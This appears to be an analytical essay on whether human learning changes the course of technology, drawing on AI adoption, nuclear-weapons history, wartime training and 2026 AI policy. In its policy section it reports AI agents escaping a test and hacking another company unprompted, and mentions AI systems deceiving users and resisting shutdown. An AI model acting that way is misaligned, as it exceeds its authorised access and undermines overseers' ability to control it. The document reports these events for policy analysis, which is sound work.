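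AI research is the most important case because so few people have to adopt a new model. A company that builds AI can use the model in its own laboratory before announcing it, and its researchers already know how it works. The speed-up METR estimated at Anthropic concerns this kind of work, which doesn't depend on hospitals or schools learning to use AI.

People may also be checking less of this research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8 points lower for those that did, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor had submitted. Among people running fleets of AI agents, however, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.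 Public code may not be typical of the organisations' private work.

Adoption could still affect AI research indirectly. One question in *Lab vs. Life*, an essay comparing forecasts of fast and slow AI progress, is whether a company can develop AGI entirely inside a laboratory. Employers who are slow to adopt AI will also slow its development if models have to learn from real jobs, but not if practice on code, mathematics and simulated work is enough.

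*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 survey in which AI researchers expected a long gap between capability and adoption. Their median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. This 69-year gap is weak evidence about adoption, because the second date was 48 years earlier than in the previous survey, and changes in wording can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. Sarma and colleagues regard AI's contribution to AI research as the most relevant early sign of rapid gains.

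Cyberattacks don't depend on wide adoption either. An attacker with a capable model needs no cooperation from the victims, while thousands of organisations may have to install a fix to defend against the attack. Slow learning therefore delays the defence more than the attack. To gain a military advantage, an armed force would usually have to train people and change its procedures, but it is one institution rather than a whole society. A model that could disable an enemy's networks might give a country an advantage before most of its soldiers had learned to use AI.

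Jobs, medicine and schooling depend much more on ordinary users. Employers have to work out which tasks to hand over to AI before they can reorganise jobs, and teachers have to change lessons and exams. Doctors answer to regulators and can face lawsuits. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on diagnoses, up from 11% a year earlier. Those figures are old by AI standards, but doctors still have those legal obligations.

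For someone deciding whether to study, an adoption lag moves the deadline. If AI arrives in exactly T years but the learner's work keeps its value for another d years while a profession adapts, the break-even multiple for L years of learning becomes

(T + d) / (T + d − L)

If AI arrived in three years and hospitals took ten more to adapt, a doctor who spent five years learning how to introduce AI safely would need to become only about 1.6 times as productive to make up for the time spent learning. Someone hoping to influence AI research might have almost none of those ten extra years.

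### Slowing and steering

An adoption lag can change when something happens without changing what happens. If y(t) is how hospitals would use AI at time t, a delay of d years gives

y(t − d)

which is the same series of events, only later. Steering means replacing y with a different series, for instance one in which hospitals buy a different system or require a doctor to confirm each diagnosis.

People can delay an outcome by not having learned enough. If doctors take five years to trust a diagnostic system and then use it exactly as its maker intended, they have delayed its use, but their understanding has not otherwise changed the outcome. Doctors who learn quickly may shorten the delay. Slow learning is therefore a good reply to the timing claim wherever adoption depends on users' learning, but it doesn't answer the influence claim.

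Narayanan and Kapoor call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, and they want people to use the delay to steer AI's effects. They argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so workers, companies and governments have many chances to shape them. Whether people take those chances depends on what they learn during the delay.

The startup experiment provides some evidence that learning can affect where firms use AI as well as how much. The firms that studied other companies' examples found more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. Their revenue nearly doubled, but their demand for labour didn't change.

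At He and colleagues' company, the chief technology officer set a target for the number of pull requests. Developers eventually met it, but people were reviewing less of the code, which the pull request count didn't show. He and colleagues recommend also setting targets for the extent and depth of review, and deciding in advance which changes can skip a human check. A manager has to understand how code review works to see why review targets are needed.

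Delay also does harm. If an AI system would save lives, patients die while hospitals learn to use it. Some groups also learn faster than others. If a company's lawyers understand a new product within six months and the regulator needs three years, the company may write the standard contract before the regulator has formed a view.

That gives the contracts lawyer another way to use what they learn about testing AI. Hospitals that buy diagnostic systems need contracts that set out who tests each new version, who checks its answers and who pays for its mistakes. If the lawyer drafts one of the first such contracts and other hospitals copy it, two years of study could affect how thousands of doctors use AI, even if it doesn't change when they start.

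## Whether learning changed the course of nuclear weapons and wartime production

The lawyer's contract matters only if hospitals would have used AI differently without it. According to the influence claim, they would have used it the same way, because money, competition or the technology itself determines the outcome regardless of what people understand. Nobody can test this on transformative AI yet, but people faced comparable problems in the twentieth century. After 1945, political leaders had to learn what nuclear weapons were useful for and how to avoid using them by accident. During the Second World War, American laboratories and factories had to prepare adults for unfamiliar work within weeks.

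### Does technology follow a fixed path?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along a more or less fixed course, to which society has to adapt. Determinists point to inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. If one inventor had never learned the necessary science, another would probably have made the same invention soon afterwards.

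Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and within about four months teams in Paris and New York had each found that splitting uranium releases more neutrons, which makes a chain reaction possible. Competition can also push governments to build a weapon that all of them would prefer not to exist, because none can be sure its rivals will hold back. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb only four years after Hiroshima.

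Michael Nielsen, Matuschak's co-author on tools for thought, rejects determinism for advanced technology. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, allows that the simplest inventions may be close to inevitable but argues that the number of possible designs grows exponentially as technology becomes more complex. Suppose a device depends on *n* yes-or-no choices. There are then

2ⁿ

possible devices, or about 10³⁰ if *n* is 100. Engineers who had tried a billion of these every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than one in a thousand. People will therefore never build most possible technologies, and in Nielsen's view their ideas and institutions help select the ones they do build.

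The number of possible designs doesn't show that people's understanding determines which ones get built. Most of those 10³⁰ devices would be useless or nearly identical, and rivals might all converge on the few that win wars or make money. Nielsen's greatest fear is that AI will find simple, cheap ways to cause mass destruction, and once science is advanced enough, those might be hard to avoid discovering. But people can still affect the order in which technologies arrive. Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) gives the example of an effective missile shield, whose consequences would depend on whether countries built it before or after they had long-range missiles.

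Even if someone was bound to build an atomic bomb, that didn't settle which nuclear weapons would be built, how many, or by which countries. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard described a hydrogen bomb containing cobalt that he thought could, in small numbers, make the whole world uninhabitable. No country is known to have built one. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000 now. The laws of physics didn't change, so they can't explain these numbers. Learning is one possible explanation, along with cost, fear and the end of the Cold War.

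### What counts as nuclear learning

In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, the political scientist Joseph Nye (1987) tried to separate learning from these other causes. He distinguished simple learning, in which people find better means to the same goal, from complex learning, in which they notice that their goals conflict and change their priorities. A general shows simple learning by buying submarines instead of bombers after discovering that bombers are easy to destroy on the ground. It would be complex learning if the general concluded that neither country can be safe while the other fears a surprise attack, and so supported limits on both countries.

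Both kinds count as learning in this report if they last. A change of tactics without a new belief is neither kind. For example, a government that makes fewer threats because an election is near may resume them afterward.

Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, points out that leaders have to learn how destructive nuclear weapons are and then decide what to infer from that. Some infer that every country should give them up, some that each side should be able to retaliate but have no reason to strike first, and others that their own side should seek superiority. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought the weapons' obvious destructiveness would make almost any leader cautious. If he was right, this would support the influence claim, since leaders would behave in much the same way however much they had studied. Knopf replies that people have to learn which actions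 make a nuclear war more likely.

Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller doubt that governments have learned much about nuclear weapons. In a chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022), they write that what they call the nuclear learning argument requires that nuclear-armed states change their behaviour, that the change make relations more stable, and that learning be the cause. The drop in Soviet–American crises after the early 1960s would meet the first two conditions, but the settlement of disputes in Europe could explain it equally well. Tensions rose again when relations worsened in the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union also kept plans to use nuclear weapons first, and President Nixon considered using them in Vietnam.

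Bell and Miller give several reasons why governments learn badly. Secrecy keeps evidence from people who could challenge the official view. Armed forces tend to favour offensive plans. Nuclear weapons affect most crises only in the background, so it is hard to tell what they achieved. A rival may also exploit a state that learns restraint.

India and Pakistan illustrate the last problem. After both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, concluded that the two countries now had to live in harmony. In February 1999, India and Pakistan agreed to work to reduce the risk of accidents. Within months, Pakistani troops had crossed into Indian-held territory at Kargil. Bell and Miller think Pakistan had learned that nuclear weapons made Indian retaliation less likely, and that its behaviour then pushed India towards more aggressive policies.

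This counts against the hope that experience makes nuclear states safer, but it doesn't support the influence claim. If Pakistani officials acted on a dangerous lesson, what they had learned still affected the outcome. The influence claim would hold here only if Pakistan would have sent the troops whatever its officials believed about nuclear weapons.

### From the Bay of Pigs to the missile crisis

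In April 1961 Kennedy approved a CIA plan to land about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and start a revolt against Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. Several advisers had doubted the plan but said little in meetings. The psychologist Irving Janis later made the episode a leading example of groupthink, the tendency of a close group to suppress disagreement.

Eighteen months later, American planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. This time Kennedy gathered a wider range of advisers and let them argue in secret for most of a week. He stayed away from some meetings so that they would speak more freely. Small groups wrote rival plans and criticised each other's. On the first day, most of those present leaned towards an air strike. By the end of the week, Kennedy had chosen a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to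 withdraw the missiles. The Americans didn't know that Soviet troops in Cuba also had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion.

The sequence from lesson to decision to result is unusually clear, but more had changed than President Kennedy's way of taking advice. The danger was far greater in 1962, and the advisers had several days to change their minds. Robert Kennedy thought a 24-hour deadline would have produced a much riskier decision, which suggests that time mattered too. The two explanations are compatible, because better ways of arguing would have been of little use without those days.

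Kennedy also drew on older history. *Learning and foreign policy* (Levy, 1994) lists the crisis among several in which leaders invoked the "lessons of Munich", meaning that concessions to an aggressor encourage further aggression. That lesson favoured firmness. Kennedy had also recently read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, about how governments blundered into the First World War, and his brother said he was determined not to repeat their mistakes. Leaders can pick a lesson to suit a decision they have already made, so quoting history is weak evidence of having learned from it. The change in how Kennedy ran his meetings is better evidence, because he made it before he knew what he would decide.

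In Nye's terms, this was simple learning. After the Bay of Pigs, the Kennedy administration still wanted to overthrow Castro and began a secret campaign of sabotage. Fear of another American invasion was one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba. What Kennedy learned about taking advice may have helped end the crisis peacefully, but reconsidering the goal of overthrowing Castro might have prevented it.

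### Accidents and false alarms

Officials also learned from accidents. In January 1968 an American B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland and scattered radioactive material over the ice. Another B-52 had dropped its bombs over Spain two years earlier after a mid-air collision. The US Air Force had been keeping some armed bombers in the air at all times, and it stopped almost immediately after the Greenland crash.

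Bell and Miller cite a count of 19 American accidents involving nuclear weapons in the 1950s, 12 in the 1960s and only one between 1970 and 1980. Long-range missiles had made bomber patrols with nuclear weapons less necessary, so the Air Force gave up less by ending them than it would have ten years earlier. Even so, the crashes led directly to a new procedure under which bombers no longer carried nuclear weapons on patrol and so couldn't drop them. The United States also fitted locks to many weapons to prevent unauthorised use. After the Cuban missile crisis, it agreed with the Soviet Union to set up a direct hotline between the two governments.

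They were less successful with false alarms. In 1979 somebody put a training tape into an American warning computer, which showed a huge Soviet attack. The national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was minutes from waking President Carter when staff discovered the mistake. The following year faulty computer chips caused more false alarms. Preventing a particular mistake, such as loading the wrong tape, is much easier than making a complicated system safe from mistakes nobody has thought of.

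### Rotblat, Pugwash and the treaties

Joseph Rotblat and John Wheeler, physicists on the American atomic bomb project, had much the same technical knowledge but drew opposite conclusions from it. Rotblat left in late 1944, after learning that Germany was no longer trying to build a bomb. Nielsen notes that Rotblat knew leaving wouldn't affect whether the Allies built or used one. Wheeler wished the project had finished sooner, because his brother died fighting in Italy in 1944.

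Rotblat had more influence after the American Castle Bravo test in March 1954. The designers expected the bomb to release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not react. Fallout reached people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Rotblat used Japanese measurements of the fallout to work out that the bomb had produced much more radioactivity than American officials had admitted, and he published the result. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War, many of whom also advised their governments, met privately to discuss nuclear dangers.

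Fear of fallout spread well beyond scientists. Knopf finds that protests in the United States and abroad led President Eisenhower's administration to make a test ban its priority in arms talks, although Eisenhower had preferred other proposals. But protesters had little influence over the details once negotiations began. In 1962 American and Soviet Pugwash scientists made a detailed proposal for sealed automatic stations that could detect underground tests, and Khrushchev took up the idea. The two governments still couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow, so they settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal.

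Kennedy's own view also mattered. In June 1963 he announced that the United States would stop testing above ground, to show the Soviet Union that he was serious about a deal. IGCC's *Five Questions on What History Can Teach Us About Today’s Nuclear World* describes the decision as his alone. The two countries and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August, and radioactive fallout declined over the following years. But the arms race didn't slow much, and most American nuclear tests took place after the treaty, underground. Public learning about fallout therefore had a large effect on fallout and a much smaller one on nuclear weapons.

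Pugwash may have contributed more to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against missiles. At a conference in India in January 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that such defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. Their Soviet colleagues were unconvinced, and the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the argument when he met President Johnson in 1967. His government signed the treaty five years later, and the treaty was based largely on the same reasoning.

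The Soviet leaders also had simpler reasons to sign. Their defences worked poorly, and the United States had started building a system that might have been better. Scientists who had spent years discussing the problem could explain how a treaty would help, but it isn't clear that their explanation was decisive. Not everyone accepted the explanation for good, either. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and Bell and Miller argue that it had never fully given up seeking nuclear superiority.

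Mikhail Gorbachev is a better example of complex learning. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control* contrasts earlier Soviet leaders' more tactical approach with Gorbachev's belief that neither power could be secure unless both were. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests from 1985 to 1987 and let American scientists put seismic equipment near a test site, which earlier leaders would probably have seen as spying. In 1987 he and President Reagan agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. The Soviet economy was in trouble, so another leader might also have wanted to cut military spending. But Gorbachev's immediate predecessors had faced many of the same economic problems and offered nothing similar.

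### Petrov and Arkhipov

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The exhausted captain reportedly ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer aboard, helped calm him. In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre when satellites appeared to detect five American missiles. Petrov decided the alarm was false and reported a malfunction.

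Nielsen credits each of them with stopping a full-scale nuclear exchange, but no one can know whether they did. Petrov's superiors would still have had to believe the warning and order an attack, and accounts differ about how close the submarine's captain came to firing. Gavin suggests in *How Dangerous?* that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the missile crisis, which would make Petrov's decision less important.

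Both cases are good evidence that one person's judgment can matter in an emergency, but weaker evidence that learning shaped that judgment. Petrov knew that the satellite system was new and that a real American attack would probably involve far more than five missiles, and he later said his civilian education had helped him think for himself. Arkhipov had survived a reactor accident on another submarine the year before, which may have made him more cautious or just given him more authority with the crew. Temperament could explain either decision, and historians can't separate it from learning because there were no similar officers without that knowledge or experience to compare.

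### Training adults in a hurry

When scientists began arriving at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico in 1943, many had worked on parts of the bomb project without knowing how the parts fitted together. That April the physicist Robert Serber gave them five introductory lectures on what was known about building a bomb. A colleague turned the lectures into 24 pages of notes, which the laboratory gave to later arrivals.

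The lectures were short because the scientists already knew most of the physics. They had learned it over years, for other purposes, and needed only the few ideas that connected it to this job. They had harder things to learn in 1944, when they found that their design for a plutonium bomb wouldn't work. That August the laboratory reorganised around a little-understood alternative, which used explosives to crush the plutonium from all sides. They tested it successfully 11 months later. Strong competition and huge resources helped, but the project couldn't have succeeded without what its staff learned in those months.

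The American government also ran much larger training programmes. One gave engineers, physicists and chemists three months of training in subjects such as explosives and aircraft design, and gave managers 18 months of business education. *Creating the “American Way” of Business* (Giorcelli, 2024) reports that the programme trained almost 1.8 million people in six years.

The best estimates of what such training achieved come from a different programme, Training Within Industry, which taught managers and supervisors in companies with war contracts. Its three courses covered instructing new workers, managing people and improving how a job is done. Each course consisted of five two-hour meetings for groups of up to ten people, who practised on problems from their own workplace. The instructors had only about 50 hours of training.

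Bianchi and Giorcelli (2022), in *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, studied all 11,575 companies that applied. The government had meant to train every one of them but ran short of instructors, so only 6,056 received a course. This gave the researchers two groups to compare from five years before the training to ten years after it. In simplified form, they calculated

effect = (change in trained companies) − (change in untrained companies)

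which removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as the post-war boom. They compared companies in the same county and industry that had applied on the same date. The two groups had been growing at similar rates before the training, and neither the companies' size nor their earlier results predicted which of them got it.

| Time since training | Effect on sales | Effect on productivity |
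|---|---|---|
| One year | +5.3% | +6% |
| Ten years | +16% | +27% |

The training's effect on sales peaked at nearly 22% in the eighth year. Companies improved mainly in the subjects they had studied. Those that took the course on managing people, for example, had fewer strikes and paid more performance bonuses. Suppliers and customers of the trained companies became more productive too. The gains lasted even where many trained managers left, which suggests that the training had changed how the companies worked as well as what the managers knew.

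These effects are very large for so little teaching. If the trained companies were of average size, the courses amounted to about three to six hours per employee. The government didn't assign the training by lottery, so hidden differences between the companies could explain part of the gain. The main estimates also cover only companies that stayed in business for the whole period, although Bianchi and Giorcelli got similar results when they included the others. They found financial records for every applicant, which is remarkable for data this old, and an independent check would be useful.

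The estimates don't support Giorcelli's conclusion that investment in management was "pivotal" to winning the war. Only 8% of the trained companies had started the courses before 1943, and most of the gains came after the war ended. The companies that applied employed about 40% of American manufacturing workers, and roughly half of those workers were in companies that got training. A 6% rise in productivity at the trained companies would have increased total manufacturing output by a little over 1%. Gains among suppliers and the longer courses for engineers and managers would add to this, but the United States and its allies already had far more people and materials than their enemies.

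The training changed what thousands of companies could do, but as far as anyone can tell, it didn't change who won the war. It probably mattered more after the war, in a way that nobody designing a ten-hour course for American supervisors in 1940 could have planned. American occupation authorities taught the same methods in Japan, where, according to Giorcelli, they contributed to the Toyota-inspired system that made Japanese manufacturers the most productive in the world by the 1980s.

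### Luck and time

Historians can study the Cold War at leisure partly because it didn't end in a nuclear war, and the lessons that people remember are mostly ones that seemed to work. Eighty-one years without nuclear weapons in war might reflect learning, but chance could also explain it. If the risk of nuclear war were 1% every year, the probability of getting through 81 years would be

0.99^81 ≈ 0.44

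If the risk of nuclear war were 2% a year, the chance of avoiding one for this long would still be about 0.19, so we can't conclude from the long peace that leaders learned to keep the risk low. Individual cases are more informative because they include the decisions people made. But we can't test how the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 would have gone with the advisers Kennedy had during the Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961.

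Several of the decisions followed quickly from the experience behind them, while others took most of a decade:

| Experience | Later decision | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Thule crash, January 1968 | End of routine flights with nuclear weapons | Days |
| Missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline agreement, June 1963 | 8 months |
| Bay of Pigs, April 1961 | Kennedy's handling of the missile crisis, October 1962 | 18 months |
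| Conference paper on missile defence, January 1964 | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, May 1972 | 8 years |
| Castle Bravo, March 1954 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | 9 years |

If transformative AI arrives within three years, as some forecasters expect, there may be time for lessons like those in the first three rows but not for those in the last two. Even the 1972 treaty came fairly early in the history of nuclear weapons. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, in *Meeting the Challenges of the New Nuclear Age*, describes the competition as unmanaged until 1970 and dates the decline of the nuclear order from 2000. So the two governments took about 25 years to begin building a system of restraint in earnest, then worked on it for 30 years before it began to erode.

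AI may also be harder to learn about than nuclear weapons. Officials in 1972 were dealing with missiles that worked on much the same principles as those of 1962, but an AI model can be out of date within months. Private companies make many of the important decisions about AI, and they may keep their accidents secret, as armies do. AI can help people learn, but it can also give the advice that people used to give. Missiles could do neither, so the nuclear cases test the influence claim but not the replacement claim.

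The decisions in the table took longest when rival governments had to agree on a treaty. The Air Force could ground its armed bombers, and Kennedy could change his meetings, without anyone else's agreement. Even with only a few years, governments can change their own procedures soon after an accident, provided somebody in charge understands what went wrong. A treaty is likely to come in time only if officials on both sides have learned much of what they need to know before they start to negotiate.

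## How people's understanding is shaping decisions about AI now

Late in 2026, a recent finding by a few researchers led the US government and two leading AI companies to speed up a change that affects almost everyone who uses the internet. This is the clearest recent example of new knowledge changing a decision about AI. In most other cases from 2025 and 2026, people changed their minds quickly, but laws and company plans have so far changed much less.

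### A faster change of encryption

OpenAI and Anthropic were each trying out models they had not yet released when their researchers discovered, independently of one another, that some of the cryptographic methods internet security relies on have mathematical weaknesses. Both companies disclosed this in a joint statement on 5 December. They had already told the US government, and they are keeping their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries secret. The weaknesses don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and should also withstand quantum computers. On 2 December the government called for a faster move to those standards. Both companies are bringing their switch forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027.

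The switch would probably have happened anyway, because organisations had already begun it in response to quantum computers. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green thought this was an ideal moment for AI to become good at codebreaking (quoted in Willison, 2026). What the researchers learned moved the date of the switch by several years. That matters if an attacker finds the same weaknesses in the meantime, which is possible because the weaknesses have always existed and other laboratories are also building capable models.

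Very few people know what the weaknesses are, so a bank's head of security has to decide how fast to switch without seeing the evidence, and must judge whether to trust the companies and the government. Publishing the details would help them decide, but it would also teach attackers.

AI helped make these discoveries, which partly supports the replacement claim, but people still had to confirm them and choose what to do. Two results from July differ in how hard they are to check. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new way to attack a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code against a smaller version of the scheme. The AES result is harder to confirm, and even if someone wrote a computer-checked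 proof, experts would often have to check that it proved the right theorem.

HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published an attack on it, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). They could test the attack themselves, and nobody had deployed HAWK yet, so withdrawing it did not disrupt any users.

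### Congress and a resignation

Members of Congress were slower to agree on what worried them. At a House subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026, one member asked about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, another about AI-made pornography of real people, and a third about AI refusing to help soldiers use lethal force, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Min's office, 2026).

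In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi* reports that nobody had told the agents to do this and that at first nobody knew about it. The same month, members of both parties backed a bill that would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their AI systems. Six House members proposed another that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

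In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused it and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist who stayed at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that AI could kill everyone. CNA's *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that the warnings drew a broader reaction than earlier ones from AI company staff, including from lawmakers who seldom speak forcefully about AI. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the hack and asked for answers by 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues to a private briefing.

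The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already given Coxon's central warning in May 2023, when they signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But a policy adviser said in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* that most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. Those politicians may have learned more about how seriously some of the people building AI took the danger than about AI itself.

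Several of the proposals predated the warning. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said in July that he had been working on a bill "for quite a while". California's governor signed a law on AI auditors in the same week as Coxon's warning, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026), but the state legislature must already have passed it. Coxon probably brought these ideas more attention and supporters, but the hack and months of earlier work explain most of their content.

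Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence later that month, but it has not become law. The November midterms may have done more for the chances of federal legislation. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) argues that this made strong AI laws much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign them. It also reports little sign that AI decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. If Congress passes a strong law in 2027, the small number of people who spent 2026 learning about AI may have shaped its text, even if most voters elected that Congress for other reasons.

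### Briefing legislators in Britain

The best records of politicians changing their positions come from ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent superintelligence. lgonza reports in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* that the group began approaching British legislators in December 2024 with about three staff and no contacts. By May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 legislators had signed a statement that cites the risk of extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Ninety-three of them sat at Westminster and the rest in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Among politicians who had not supported the campaign before their meeting, about 48.5% signed. The report was written by members of a community that works with ControlAI, a conflict of interest it discloses.

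Even if all 160 meetings had been with people who had not yet signed, that success rate would give only about 78 signatures, so dozens must have signed by email or before their meeting. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez writes that support spread more easily after the first 40 or 50 signatures, because supporters introduced their colleagues and more constituents wrote in. Some signatories may have followed people they trusted without learning much about AI.

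García Martínez, who has given most of the briefings, found that legislators were very surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive users or resist being shut down. Parliamentary staff and some MPs had predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". García Martínez also credits events outside the meetings, such as the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI progress.

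The campaign has changed what Parliament discusses. The House of Lords has since held two debates, and MPs from three parties proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI drafted it and advised on Sanders's American bill, so neither bill would be likely to exist in its present form without the group. More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, but his government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

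An earlier British campaign gives some idea of how much support a new kind of law may need. Friends of the Earth began asking for a binding climate law in May 2005. It persuaded 412 MPs, 64% of the House of Commons, to sign a motion, while ControlAI's signatories made up about 7%. The Climate Change Act became law in November 2008. The climate campaigners also got about 200,000 people to write to MPs, and most politicians already accepted that climate change was real.

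### How readily informed people change their minds

Nearly half of the unconvinced politicians who met ControlAI signed, a very high rate compared with what happened when researchers asked well-informed people to persuade one another. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 80 experts on various dangers and 89 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events a year or two ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers put them in teams and offered prizes, expecting the two groups to converge on good estimates, but the groups did not converge on most of the risks.

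In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more time, bringing together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. They could summarise each other's arguments well, but *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports that their estimates hardly moved.

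An audience at Harvard changed its views much more in about an hour. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk there, discussed objections with a moderator and answered questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event.

| Group | Time spent | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
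|---|---|---|---|
| 11 sceptics | 80 hours | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| 11 concerned experts | 31 hours | 25% | 20% |
| 89 people at a Harvard talk | About 1 hour | 50% | 70% |

The forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The audience estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded, so the levels of the two groups' estimates aren't comparable, but the changes are still informative. Of the 15 people at the talk who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

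These results are consistent if people change their views most when they first hear an argument, since those who have spent years on it have little new to hear. The Harvard figures probably exaggerate the effect, because people chose to attend, the speaker helped write the study, and the audience answered the second survey right after the talk. Nobody checked whether the new views lasted, which they must to count as learning here. A minister whose views shift 20 points after an hour with Soares might shift back after meeting a chip company.

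The experts' stubbornness may be reasonable. A consistent forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by the chance of each piece of news:

P(disaster) = P(news) × P(disaster | news) + P(no news) × P(disaster | no news)

The institute gives the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and sees a 20% chance of an alarming discovery by 2030. The discovery would raise the estimate to 3.37%, and its absence would lower it to 0.41%. The sceptic would learn a good deal from either result, but their estimate would stay far below the concerned group's. One of the best questions the two groups found was whether evaluators would discover dangerous abilities such as evading shutdown. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups on average.

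Sceptics wanted demonstrations and gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. Similarly, in 2026 a real hack influenced Congress more than years of papers predicting one. Three of the six concerned experts who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. They evidently believed that other people's learning would affect the outcome.

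Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that now have answers, and shows that both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Over all subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no relation to how dangerous a person thought AI was. The scores therefore do little to help officials decide which experts to believe about extinction. In November 2025 the institute launched a panel of 339 experts who answer new questions roughly every month, so researchers will be able to see who changes their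 mind and when.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast in about three months. Limitless Podcast records that he earlier gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, and for a year and a half he had argued that models lacked basic abilities to learn. Early in 2026, he would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) dates it to 2030 at the latest, and possibly 2027. He cites AI's sudden success in mathematics, METR's report on Anthropic, and AI companies' own figures. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading over 26% of the company's AI research work by August, up from under 1% in February.

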